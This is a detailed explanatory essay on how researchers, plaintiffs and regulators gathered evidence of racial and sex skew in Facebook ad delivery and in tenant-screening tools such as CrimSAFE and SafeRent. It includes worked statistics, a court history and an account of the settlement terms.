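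Equal budgets matter because the budget alone can change who sees an ad. When the researchers ran one ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budget and less than 45% men at the highest. They took this as support for the hypothesis that women cost more to reach.

### What the 2019 ads revealed

The housing ads varied in price and in whether the home was for rent or for sale. All linked to real listings in North Carolina. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73% Black, while one for cheap houses for sale reached an audience about 51% Black. The audiences differed little by sex.

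The 73% was close to the result for a baseline ad that linked to Google's home page and had nothing to do with housing. The lists were half Black and half white, but Black voters may have been more likely to have Facebook accounts or to be online during the test. The ads for cheap houses departed from the baseline by reaching a larger share of white users.

The audiences for job ads differed far more. The researchers advertised 11 occupations, each with five different pictures, and used the same targeting for every ad. The audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi companies. The racial figures for jobs are less reliable than those for housing, because the researchers ran the job ads on a single large list without swapping the regions. Facebook reports sex directly, so this weakness doesn't affect the figures for men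 and women.

In another experiment, the researchers made pictures likely to interest men or women 98% transparent, so that a person would see only a white square. When the ads were targeted at the whole United States, the audience was still about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software was evidently classifying each image automatically and using the result to choose an audience before anyone had clicked.

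A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that the company stood against discrimination in any form and had made important changes to its targeting tools. The company had also been looking at its delivery system and talking to academics and civil rights experts, according to the statement in MIT Technology Review. The targeting changes could not fix what the researchers had measured, because the researchers had used neutral targeting. The changes might even make delivery matter more because, as Ali and colleagues pointed out, advertisers who lose precise targeting options tend to choose larger audiences, which leaves more of the sorting to Facebook. The company responded similarly later that year, telling ProPublica that it had "gone above and beyond others" after a further audit found that one of its audience-building tools still favored some groups.

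### What a z-score can prove

Two ads will never reach exactly the same mix of people, so the researchers need a way to tell a real difference from luck. They use a z-score, which divides the gap between the two ads by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each ad's audience that belong to the group in question, p is the share for both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes.

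In an invented example, two apartment ads get 1,500 impressions each. Black users account for 840 of the first ad's impressions (56%) and 660 of the second's (44%). The combined share is 50%, so the formula's denominator is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/1,500), or about 0.018. The gap is 0.12, so z is about 6.6. Researchers often treat anything above 1.96 as significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one in this example less than once in ten billion tries.

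If the ads were properly paired, this result proves that the platform delivered them differently by race. It doesn't show which ad's delivery was unusual, what caused the difference, or whether anyone intended it. A high z-score also doesn't mean that the gap is large. With 150,000 impressions per ad, a gap of one percentage point would give a z-score of about 5.5. The 12-point gap is the figure to use when judging how much harm the system might do, while the z-score of 6.6 is only evidence that the gap is real.

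The formula also assumes that every impression is independent, but one person may see an ad several times. If everyone in the example saw the ad three times, the 1,500 impressions would represent only 500 people, and the z-score would fall to 3.8. The gap would still be significant, but a smaller one might not be. Ali and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting the people each ad reached. They also set a stricter cutoff of 2.576, which chance alone would exceed about 1% of the time.

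Even a strict cutoff produces false alarms if researchers make enough comparisons. Comparing 11 occupations in pairs takes 55 tests, so at least one spurious difference would be fairly likely. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. Most of the differences between jobs remained significant.

A result like the hypothetical one would help a Fair Housing Act plaintiff with only the first of the three steps in the disparate impact test.

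### Ruling out qualifications

Most people with logging experience are men, so Facebook could plausibly argue that its software was selecting qualified workers when it delivered the lumber ads. Federal employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, and a platform might claim the same exception.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule out differences in qualifications as the explanation for skewed ad delivery. They paired ads for the same kind of job at two companies, one of which had a much larger share of men in its workforce. For example, someone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's is also qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart. If the Instacart ad reaches a larger share of women, the platform must be responding to something other than qualifications,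 such as a record of who has shown interest in each company before.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three separate audiences for each pair. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of the people who see an ad, so they adapted the location method, taking men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half.

| Job | Employer expected to draw men | Employer expected to draw women | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
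|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women at jewelry stores) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, every gap was in the expected direction. The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, so it is a rough guide to drivers in North Carolina, but the test only requires a general difference between the two workforces.

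The LinkedIn results are useful mainly as a check on the method. If the design created gaps, they should have appeared on both platforms. The one significant LinkedIn result barely crossed the threshold, and Imana and colleagues noted that it ran against the expected direction. However, these results do not rule out bias on LinkedIn, because its sales ads drew only 349 to 521 impressions each, and with samples that small a gap of less than about six percentage points would not have been significant.

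The researchers also tested whether the advertiser's choice of goal caused the skew. They had first asked Facebook to find people likely to apply for the jobs, which leads the software to predict who will respond. When they asked it to show the ads to as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but they were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. The choice of goal can therefore make the skew worse, but it doesn't account for all of it.

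Facebook could still argue that women are more likely to click on the Instacart ad. The paired jobs rule out qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but they can't rule out a difference in interest, and predicting interest is the service Facebook sells. The researchers left open the legal question of whether such a difference would justify the skew.

Nobody in this line of work ran the equivalent test for housing. That test would compare ads for two similar apartments at the same rent, in buildings whose existing tenants differ by race. The 2019 housing ads differed in price and in whether the home was for rent or for sale, so Facebook could argue that the ads appealed to people in different financial circumstances.

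### From jobs to colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) used the same idea to test for racial skew. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which admitted a large share of applicants and offered online degrees. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.

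These ads ran in 2023 and 2024, after Meta introduced a system to reduce skew in housing, job and credit ads. The system did not cover education ads. The first ads used near-identical wording and showed only a campus or a logo. Each of the three pairs ran on two audiences, with the regions swapped, for six runs in total. The for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six, and the gap was significant in five.

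The researchers then switched to ads in the colleges' own style, which more often pictured Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. In one comparison for the Strayer pair, the gap grew from 7 percentage points to 11. The gap was significant for all three pairs.

A final set of ads covered three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. Two of the three gaps were significant. Earlier research had linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults, so the concern is that Meta steers Black users toward a worse option, even when a college has asked for a racially balanced audience. In housing, by contrast, people are usually harmed because they never see an ad.

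Imana and colleagues describe their result as racial discrimination and argue that disparate impact law would require Meta to justify it. In 2019, Ali and colleagues more cautiously called their own result "skew" and said it was only potentially discriminatory in a legal sense. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because two colleges are harder to match than two delivery jobs. Colleges differ in reputation, name recognition and ties to former students. Imana and colleagues acknowledge these differences and tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and choosing people at random from states with no special link to the colleges. The gaps are good evidence that Meta's system reproduced an existing racial pattern, but a court would still have to decide whether that pattern broke the law.

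### What an advertiser account can't reveal

All of these results come from ads the researchers bought. They make it likely that real landlords' ads were skewed too, but they can't show how many were, or by how much, because outsiders can't see other advertisers' delivery reports.

They also reveal little about the cause. The transparent pictures showed that Facebook's software was classifying images, which is about as much as anyone learned from outside about how the system worked. The tests could not show what data the software had learned from, whether it used race or a substitute for race, or what a less discriminatory version would have cost Facebook. The last point matters in a lawsuit because a plaintiff may have to prove that a workable alternative exists.

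Auditors must also trust the platform's own reports. Facebook decides what counts as an impression and where it took place, and it doesn't reveal how many of the uploaded names it matched to accounts. About 10% of the ads in the 2019 race experiments went to people outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not infer their race. LinkedIn hides a county when two or fewer people there saw an ad, which removed 31% to 44% of impressions in one set of tests. If a platform misreported its figures, by mistake or on purpose, an outside auditor would have no independent record to compare them with.

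The cost of a single test is modest. The 2021 job study spent close to $5,000 on ads and took several months of research, and the six neutral runs in the education study needed 12 ads at $50 each. Costs add up for anyone who wants to repeat the tests every few months or cover many kinds of ad. Imana and colleagues suggested in 2021 that platforms could give auditors a discount, but they worried that ordinary advertisers would pose as auditors to get it.

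Testers also take on some risk. The FHA applies to anyone who causes a discriminatory housing ad to be published, so a journalist who let such an ad run might violate it. ProPublica deleted its 2017 ads as soon as Facebook approved them. It also broke its newsroom's rule against impersonation, and justified doing so by saying it had no other way to test Facebook's promises.

The academic researchers avoided these problems by targeting their ads neutrally and linking to real jobs, homes and colleges. They also used no fake user accounts, which most platforms forbid. But following the rules limits what a tester can try. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, and it may reject an unlabeled ad and the advertiser's future ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore used ads for products such as golf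 and hair care, instead of real housing, to compare ads with and without the label.

Finally, the platform controls the tools auditors use. Since January 2026, Meta has provided only 13 months of history for breakdowns of unique-count data (Cutlip, *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates*, 2025), which is a small nuisance for auditors who save their results as they go. A more serious change took effect on June 22, 2026, when Meta's ad reporting replaced DMAs, which researchers had used to infer race, with a different set of regions called Comscore Markets (Meta, *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes*, 2026). Nothing suggests that Meta did this to stop audits.

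Researchers can probably rebuild their lists around the new regions, although comparisons with earlier results will be harder. They might also use whole states, which the 2024 researchers tried with Florida and North Carolina. The gaps between paired ads were broadly similar, but the results for individual ads were less stable. The audience for one for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black in one run and 70% Black when the states were swapped. If Meta stopped reporting location altogether, this way of testing for racial skew would no longer work.

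## Getting evidence from inside the model

Anyone with a credit card can buy ads on Facebook, so outsiders could test its ad system. Tenant screening is harder to test from outside because the companies sell to landlords and their software needs a real person to look up. CrimSAFE takes an applicant's name, date of birth and address and searches for matching court records. A search for an invented applicant would find nothing, whatever the landlord's settings. The SafeRent Score also needs a real credit history.

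Fair housing groups have long tested landlords by sending them people who pose as renters. In *Cabrera v. Jakabovitz*, a 1994 case that Bryant discussed in her CoreLogic ruling, brokers told Black testers that no apartments were available but told white testers that some were. Testers can give matching stories about their jobs and incomes. But screening software checks those stories against records that testers can't change, and two testers of different races will also differ in their debts, addresses and court records.

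Researchers can't get the results either, because they go to the landlord. Federal law limits who may obtain a report on a person and for what purpose, so a researcher can't pose as a landlord to get one. A landlord could agree to help, but that would open its own decisions to scrutiny. Evidence about screening tools has therefore come mainly from applicants' requests for their own files, public statistics and lawsuits. Government investigators can demand more than an applicant can, and their case against Facebook is the best guide to what they find.

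### The applicant's own file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law, governs companies such as CoreLogic that compile reports on consumers. A landlord that rejects someone because of such a report must say so and explain how to reach the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

File disclosure helps catch a stranger's record or an outdated charge, but it reveals little about how the tool works. The law's disclosure duty does not cover risk scores, although separate provisions cover some credit scores. WinnResidential told applicants in its rejection letter that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it. Even a landlord with full access to CrimSAFE's criminal record report could not tell from it which of CoreLogic's 36 offense categories a record fell under.

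Carmen Arroyo never received the letter, but she called CoreLogic on April 27, 2016, the day after her son's rejection. She explained that she was his conservator, the person a court had appointed to manage his affairs. CoreLogic mailed her a form, which she returned in June with a copy of her court certificate but without his Social Security number. The certificate was marked as not valid without the court's impressed seal, and no seal was visible on the copy. CoreLogic wrote to the nursing home address on the form, but the letter came back unopened or undelivered, marked as a wrong address.

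When she called again in September, a representative told her that she needed a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not legally grant because of his brain injury. On November 1 she called back with a probate lawyer's advice that her conservatorship gave her broader rights than a power of attorney would, and the question went to CoreLogic's legal department. Two weeks later the company agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She sent another copy the next day, again with no visible seal, and did not return three messages about it. According to Bryant's 2020 decision, CoreLogic did not release the records until the lawsuit began, two years after the first call.

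This was the only claim the plaintiffs won at trial. Bryant ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic had broken the FCRA for four and a half months by demanding a document that Arroyo could not produce. She found the violation willful because CoreLogic's written policy did not cover people under conservatorship, whose requests the company should have foreseen. She awarded Mikhail $1,000 in damages, $3,000 in punitive damages and his lawyers' fees.

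The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that award in 2026. A consumer has a right to the file only after providing proper identification, and Arroyo had not done so even when CoreLogic finally told her what it needed. She therefore couldn't show that the earlier, impossible demand had kept the file from her. The court accepted that a late file could cause real harm, since an earlier one would have let her get the shoplifting charge dismissed sooner. Its reasoning on causation is sound, but it lets a company escape liability for months of wrong instructions if the applicant later makes a mistake of her own.

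Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic's handling of such requests had a disparate impact on disabled people. She pointed out that disabled people made up 11% of Connecticut's population and 100% of those harmed, but the second figure was based on one man. CoreLogic said it had never received another request from a conservator, and the court held that one employee's departure from the written procedure was not a policy.

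Anyone trying to audit a screening tool through file requests would face the same difficulty. One file can reveal a mistake, but finding a pattern requires many files, including those of applicants the landlord accepted, who have little reason to ask for theirs.

### Arguing from public statistics

The tenants who sued SafeRent did not know how many people of each race were turned away because of its score, so they relied on publicly available data, including racial gaps of up to 113 points in median credit scores.

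The plaintiffs' other argument was about vouchers, which they said Black and Hispanic renters were more likely to use. A score that ignores vouchers treats someone like Mary Louis, who had to pay only 31% of her rent herself, as if she might default on all of it. This argument identifies a specific flaw in the score and suggests a less discriminatory alternative, which the credit figures alone do not.

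A plaintiff can gather public statistics cheaply before suing. They were enough to persuade Kelley to let the case proceed, but they would have been weak evidence at trial. Median credit scores don't show how many people pass a particular landlord's cutoff. If the cutoff is low enough, nearly everyone passes and the gap between medians hardly matters. The medians also describe consumers in general, including homeowners and people who would never apply to the landlord's building.

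A better measure is the pass rate, the share of applicants in each group who meet the landlord's minimum score. If 48% of Black applicants and 66% of white applicants pass, for example, the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.73. Federal guidelines for employment tests treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. The FHA sets no such cutoff, but experts in housing cases can use the four-fifths figure as a rough benchmark.

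The answer depends heavily on whom the expert counts. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants of each race, and that 400 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants have vouchers:

| Applicants counted | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 0.73 |
| Voucher holders | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.00 |
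| Everyone else | 360 of 600 (60%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 0.86 |

The whole pool falls below four-fifths, but neither smaller group does. Most of the overall gap is because voucher holders rarely pass and a larger share of Black applicants have vouchers. The developer would say that the fair comparison is between people in similar financial positions, where the gap shrinks or disappears. The tenants would reply that they are challenging the practice of ignoring vouchers, and that separating the voucher holders hides its effect. The tenants have the better argument if their complaint is about vouchers, but the developer's comparison has more force if they are challenging the weight given to old debts.

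The four-fifths guideline works badly for a tool that rejects few people. Bryant noted in 2020 that CrimSAFE had found disqualifying records for fewer than 7% of Connecticut applicants since 2016. If a building's criminal record filter flagged 14% of Black applicants and 4% of white applicants, the pass rates would be 86% and 96%. Their ratio, 0.90, is well above the guideline's 0.80, even though Black applicants would be three and a half times as likely to be flagged.

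The plaintiffs in the CoreLogic case also began with national figures. They showed that Black Americans were more than four times as likely as white Americans to have ever been in jail or prison, and Hispanic Americans two and a half times as likely. They added that the disparity in Connecticut was about twice the national level for Black residents and three times for Hispanic residents.

These figures are strong evidence of unequal incarceration, but the choice of measure matters here as well. Bryant's decision included federal counts from the end of 2015:

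| People held per 100,000 | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local jails | 169 | 174 | 607 |
| Prison sentences over one year | 312 | 820 | 1,745 |

Hispanic people were held in prisons at 2.6 times the white rate, but in jails at almost the same rate. Neither figure quite matches Mikhail Arroyo's case, because CrimSAFE flagged him over a charge that never led to a conviction. The plaintiffs' expert Christopher Wildeman testified that his certainty "would be extremely high" that similar gaps existed in arrests, charges and convictions. He reasoned that the gaps in incarceration were too large to have appeared only at the last stage.

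Connecticut arrest data support Arroyo's claim about Black residents, who made up 10.6% of the population in 2016 and 29.88% of people arrested. The state did not record whether arrested people were Hispanic, so the most relevant local figure, the share of arrests, did not exist for Arroyo's own group.

Incarceration rates also vary with income. Nationally, 10.61% of Black Americans had been in jail or prison, but the figure was 14.34% among those earning less than $30,000. Most of WinnResidential's homes were subsidized, so the second figure is probably closer to the rate among its Black applicants. The plaintiffs needed CoreLogic's data to know for certain.

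### What CoreLogic had to hand over

Discovery let the plaintiffs see in much more detail how CrimSAFE worked. CoreLogic's database held more than 579 million records with over 10 million distinct descriptions of offenses. Employees and contractors had sorted these descriptions by hand into a master table. When the software found a record, it looked up the offense in the table. If the offense was missing, a person classified the record.

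The part of CrimSAFE that sorted offenses was a very long list of human decisions, which makes it easier to inspect than a score built from statistical weights. An expert who can read the list can find a bad category without running any tests. One category, for example, put some traffic accidents alongside vandalism.

The *Joint Appendix* (2024), four volumes of evidence the parties filed for the appeal, contains some of the other evidence that came out in the case. It includes a 2012 configuration form, the 2015 sales proposal, WinnResidential's settings from March 2016, its contract with CoreLogic, and the company's internal notes on Arroyo's calls. It also has excerpts from reports of CrimSAFE decisions at multiple properties between January 2016 and July 2019.

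Witnesses on both sides made concessions when questioned under oath. Jay Kacirk, an expert for CoreLogic, said that arrests without convictions would not be relevant to accepting or rejecting an applicant, though he later added that a pending charge might matter if the person could soon be in prison. Lila Kazemian, an expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged that people with past arrests are statistically more likely to be arrested again. CoreLogic also cited a federal study in which 83% of released prisoners were arrested again within nine years. This evidence bears on whether a landlord can justify the filter, which testing from outside can't establish.

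However, CoreLogic had recorded race or ethnicity only for applicants it matched with a criminal record, and for close to 80% of those. Suppose 300 of 500 matched applicants are Black. That would be a large disparity if Black people made up 20% of all applicants, and no disparity if they made up 60%. CoreLogic could not supply that share because it had never collected the data.

The plaintiffs asked the court twice in 2019 to make CoreLogic produce more information. In January 2020, Bryant ordered the company to provide the ZIP code of every Connecticut property that had used CrimSAFE in the previous ten years, but refused their other requests. An expert can use a ZIP code to estimate the racial makeup of the people likely to apply to a building, much as the ad researchers had inferred race from location. It is a poor substitute for knowing who applied, but it narrows the comparison from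 the whole country to a neighborhood. Bryant then let the plaintiffs submit a supplemental expert report over CoreLogic's objection.

CoreLogic asked her to exclude the plaintiffs' statistical experts altogether. She declined in March 2021, and on the same day limited the testimony of William Huber, one of CoreLogic's experts. The statistics could have been central to the trial, but her 2023 ruling depended on who had caused the rejection. Neither she nor the appeals court decided whether CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Black or Hispanic applicants.

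### Eight years from complaint to appeal

Part of the case took longer than gathering the evidence. According to the *Joint Appendix*, the plaintiffs sued in April 2018 and the main discovery period closed 17 months later, in September 2019. That summer, the parties spent almost ten hours in settlement conferences without reaching an agreement.

Bryant planned to hold the trial in 2020 but postponed it repeatedly because of the pandemic, the lawyers' schedules and the court's calendar. It began on March 14, 2022, stopped after two days and resumed in October. She issued her decision more than five years after the complaint, and with the appeal the case lasted almost eight years.

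By then much of the evidence was old. WinnResidential had stopped using CoreLogic's screening products in 2020. Just before the trial, both sides tried to add new exhibits, and Bryant refused because there was a lot of material and it came far too late. A court needs such a cutoff to finish a case, but the ruling then describes the software as it was years earlier, which would be a severe limitation for a product that its developer updates every few months.

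The case also took a great deal of legal work. Lawyers from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, the National Housing Law Project, the AARP Foundation and the law firm Cohen Milstein represented the plaintiffs. A few days before the trial resumed, Bryant also ordered them to give CoreLogic an email they had sent to one of its former employees, who was due to testify.

Advocacy groups may now find it harder to bring such a case. In 1982 the Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue an apartment owner whose false information had interfered with its counseling service. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a dispute over an abortion drug, the Court held that an organization cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

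The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied that rule to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had documented the resources it diverted to criminal record screening, and held that the Center never had standing to sue. The Center had asked to drop its claim five months after the appeal hearing, but the court refused and ruled on the issue. Arroyo's claim concerned Hispanic applicants. Only the Center had sued over the effect on Black applicants, so that part of the case ended after eight years without a valid ruling. A group in a similar position will now need either a rejected applicant willing to spend years as a plaintiff or proof that the software directly damaged the group's own services.

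The SafeRent case ended much earlier, when the company settled in 2024, the year after Kelley let the tenants proceed. There was no trial at which experts could present the score's weights or its pass rates by race, and no judge made findings about either. The settlement spared the tenants the long wait that Arroyo endured, but it left the public with allegations about the score rather than a detailed account like the one the CoreLogic trial produced of CrimSAFE.

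### What the government found at Facebook

HUD can begin an investigation without an injured client, and it can issue subpoenas. It filed its own complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged the company seven months later.

In its charge, HUD described Facebook's system in general terms, alleging that the company combined data about what people did on Facebook with data from other websites and offline sources.

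HUD's argument that such a system would reproduce protected groups by itself was plausible, and the ad experiments published days later supported it. But HUD mostly inferred this from how such systems work. It did not publish the model's full list of inputs, or the results of running the model with and without a suspect input. HUD's claim that some housing ads had reached almost only men or almost only women was more concrete, and it concerned real advertisers' campaigns, which the academic researchers could not examine.

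HUD and Facebook disagreed about access to data. Facebook said that it wanted to resolve the matter, but that HUD insisted on seeing sensitive information, including user data, without adequate safeguards. Facebook had a legitimate reason to be careful, since its users had not agreed to let a housing agency see their data. But checking whether a system treats groups differently requires some information about the people in them. Facebook could have run HUD's tests itself and handed over only totals, though HUD would then have had to trust the company it was investigating.

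The Justice Department's June 2022 complaint was more specific. It alleged that Facebook's algorithms took protected characteristics as inputs, a claim about the model's internals that no advertiser could have confirmed by buying ads.

These claims were never tested in court. A judge approved the settlement six days after the department filed the suit, before the department had to present its evidence or Meta had to answer it. The government presumably knew more than it published, since it was able to negotiate a technical remedy. Outsiders can use the complaint to decide what to test, but it doesn't contain the data they would need to repeat the government's analysis.

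### Comparing the ways in

| Source of evidence | Cost | Time | What it can reach | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file | Free | Two years for Arroyo, and a lawsuit | One person's records | Nothing until she sued |
| Public statistics | Low | Available before suing | Gaps in the population, not the tool's own results | Everything |
| Discovery and trial | Lawyers from four organizations for Arroyo's side | 17 months for the main discovery period; over five years to a ruling | Settings, contracts, staff testimony and results | A 61-page ruling and a large appendix, with some redactions |
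| Government investigation | Paid by taxpayers | Seven months to HUD's charge; 39 more to the lawsuit | Algorithms and internal data, if investigators get access | Detailed allegations, with little of the data behind them |

A lawsuit that reaches trial serves the public best, because witnesses face questions from the other side and a judge has to explain which witnesses were credible. But few cases get that far. A plaintiff with limited money would do better to use public statistics to get past the first motion to dismiss, then ask early for the data needed to calculate pass rates. If the developer hasn't recorded race, the plaintiff's experts need to get addresses, or some other basis for estimating it, before discovery closes.

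### Trade secrets and protective orders

Developers usually object to discovery by arguing that their models are trade secrets. A competitor could copy a score's weights, and applicants might learn to manipulate the score. Courts can address much of this concern with a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. Judge Bryant issued one on the day Arroyo sued, before CoreLogic had responded.

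The protective order let the parties exchange documents but added work. Parties who wanted to rely on confidential material had to file redacted and unredacted versions and ask permission to seal the unredacted ones. After the main round of briefs in 2019 and early 2020, Bryant had to resolve 14 such requests. She once gave the plaintiffs two extra days for a brief, partly because of the "additional complexities of complying with the protective order."

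The judge questioned the parties' confidentiality labels. In September 2019, she ordered CoreLogic to justify sealing excerpts from two depositions. Her 2020 decision drew on the unredacted filings and made some of their contents public. For example, the plaintiffs had filed under seal an exhibit on how often CoreLogic recorded race. Anyone can now read the figure of close to 80% in the ruling, though the exhibit itself could remain confidential.

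Protective orders deal well with the fear that competitors will learn how a model works, because a tenant's expert has no screening product to sell. The fear that applicants will manipulate their scores is weaker to begin with. Applicants can't edit their court records, and one who pays off a debt to raise a score may well have become a safer tenant. Neither fear justifies withholding a model from an expert who has agreed to confidentiality.

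The greater harm is to people outside the case. An expert who finds a flaw in a score may be unable to warn other tenants about it, and the next plaintiff may have to pay another expert to find it again. If the parties settle before a judge writes a detailed ruling, the evidence can stay private permanently.

Personal data is a harder problem than trade secrets, since a leak would harm users who have no part in the dispute. A court can order the parties to store the data securely and remove names, and can punish anyone who disobeys. During HUD's investigation no judge was yet overseeing the exchange of evidence, so the agency and Facebook had to agree on safeguards themselves or go to court over a subpoena.

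## Choosing what a settlement requires

Facebook and SafeRent both settled before a court could decide whether their software had broken the law, so their lawyers negotiated the remedies and had to choose which part of the system to change. In 2019 Facebook agreed to remove certain information from its ad tools. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, agreed to change who actually saw housing ads. SafeRent agreed in 2024 to stop scoring applicants who have housing vouchers. In a separate 2023 case, the screening company TransUnion agreed to make its eviction records more accurate.

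The choice also affects how easily outsiders can check afterward that the company has kept its promise.

### Fewer options for advertisers

Facebook settled five lawsuits and discrimination charges together in March 2019. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), the plaintiffs included a labor union, individual job seekers and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The Alliance and three local fair housing groups signed the housing agreement, the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019). It ran for three years from the launch of the new system.

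Facebook promised to build a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads, where advertisers would have fewer ways to choose an audience:

- Advertisers could no longer select people by age, sex or ZIP code.
- A target area had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or a town center. A circle that size covers about 700 square miles, so a landlord can't draw one around a single neighborhood.
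- Facebook would remove any option whose name described a protected group or seemed to be associated with one. Advertisers could use the remaining options to include people but not to exclude them.
- Lookalike Audiences would stop using eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and "interested in." It would also ignore which Facebook Groups people had joined. Facebook named the new version Special Ad Audiences.

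Facebook also had to create a page where anyone could search its current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people. The page helps people who are already looking for a home, but it can't replace ads that people see without searching.

Facebook paid the four housing groups $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in advertising credit. MarketBeat (2019) reported that the settlements together cost Facebook about $5 million in legal fees and other expenses.

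These terms directly addressed what ProPublica had found. A landlord could no longer tick a box to keep mothers or Spanish speakers from seeing an apartment. But Facebook had to judge each targeting option by its name, so an option with a neutral name could remain available even if nearly everyone it described belonged to one racial group.

The groups could check the menus by placing test ads, but they had to keep users from seeing them, for example by scheduling an ad two weeks ahead and then canceling it. Because no users saw these ads, the groups couldn't use them to test delivery. Facebook also agreed to meet the Alliance every six months and confirm which tools advertisers could use, but "not how those audience selection tools are used."

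### An audit of Special Ad Audiences

By December 2019, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues had tested whether the new version of Lookalike Audiences was less skewed than the old one (*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, 2019). They drew lists of 10,000 people from the public voter files of New York and North Carolina, each with a known skew, such as all women or all people over 65. They then ran each list through both tools, with the audience size set to 1% of the US population.

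To measure sex and age, the researchers ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences. They could do this because Facebook did not check whether an ad they had labeled as housing, credit or employment was one.

When the source list was all women, the ad's audience was 96.1% women with Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% women with Special Ad Audiences. When the list was all men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Age followed the same pattern, with both tools producing audiences with an average age of about 22 from a list of people aged 18 to 24.

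Some of this skew came from ad delivery. A list with equal numbers of men and women produced a Lookalike audience that was about 70% men, which the researchers attributed to the ad market or Facebook's delivery system. The 91.2% figure therefore reflects delivery as well as the targeting tool. The comparison between the tools is more reliable because delivery should have affected both in the same way.

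Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach. They built audiences from 10,000 Black voters and from 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then told Facebook to exclude a separate list of 900,000 voters of one race and noted how far the estimated reach fell. If the estimated reach of an audience fell by 37,000 and the excluded list had a reach of 81,000, about 46% of that list had been in the audience.

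| Source list | Tool | Share of the large Black list in the audience | Share of the large white list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, removing the profile fields did not narrow the racial gap. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences, but it persisted. They called the racial results suggestive, because most people in these audiences were not in the North Carolina voter file and their race was unknown.

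The researchers also imagined an employer, Facebook itself, looking for applicants who resembled its current staff. They generated every possible email address with two to five letters before @fb.com, more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

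An employer could have made this mistake in good faith, believing that Facebook had designed the tool to prevent it. Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had removed what it promised to remove in the settlement, but that the remedy was too weak.

### How proxies preserve a skew

The skew survived because of proxies, variables that stand in for an attribute that someone has removed. Suppose an invented social network has equal numbers of men and women and deletes the field for sex, but still records which pages people follow. Three of those pages each attract 70% of the women and 30% of the men. Someone who follows one of the pages is 70% likely to be a woman. If the three choices are otherwise unrelated, someone who follows all three is 93% likely to be a woman:

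0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

An algorithm that looks for people who resemble a list of women will favor users who follow all three pages. It will find mostly women without using the deleted field, even though none of the pages is a very strong proxy by itself.

Facebook could use far more than three pages. The settlement expressly let the modified tool consider people's behavior, including their app and page use and data from pixels, the pieces of code that track visits to other websites.

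Facebook could also have removed the strongest proxies, but a large model can combine many weak ones, and removing them all would leave little data for finding similar people.

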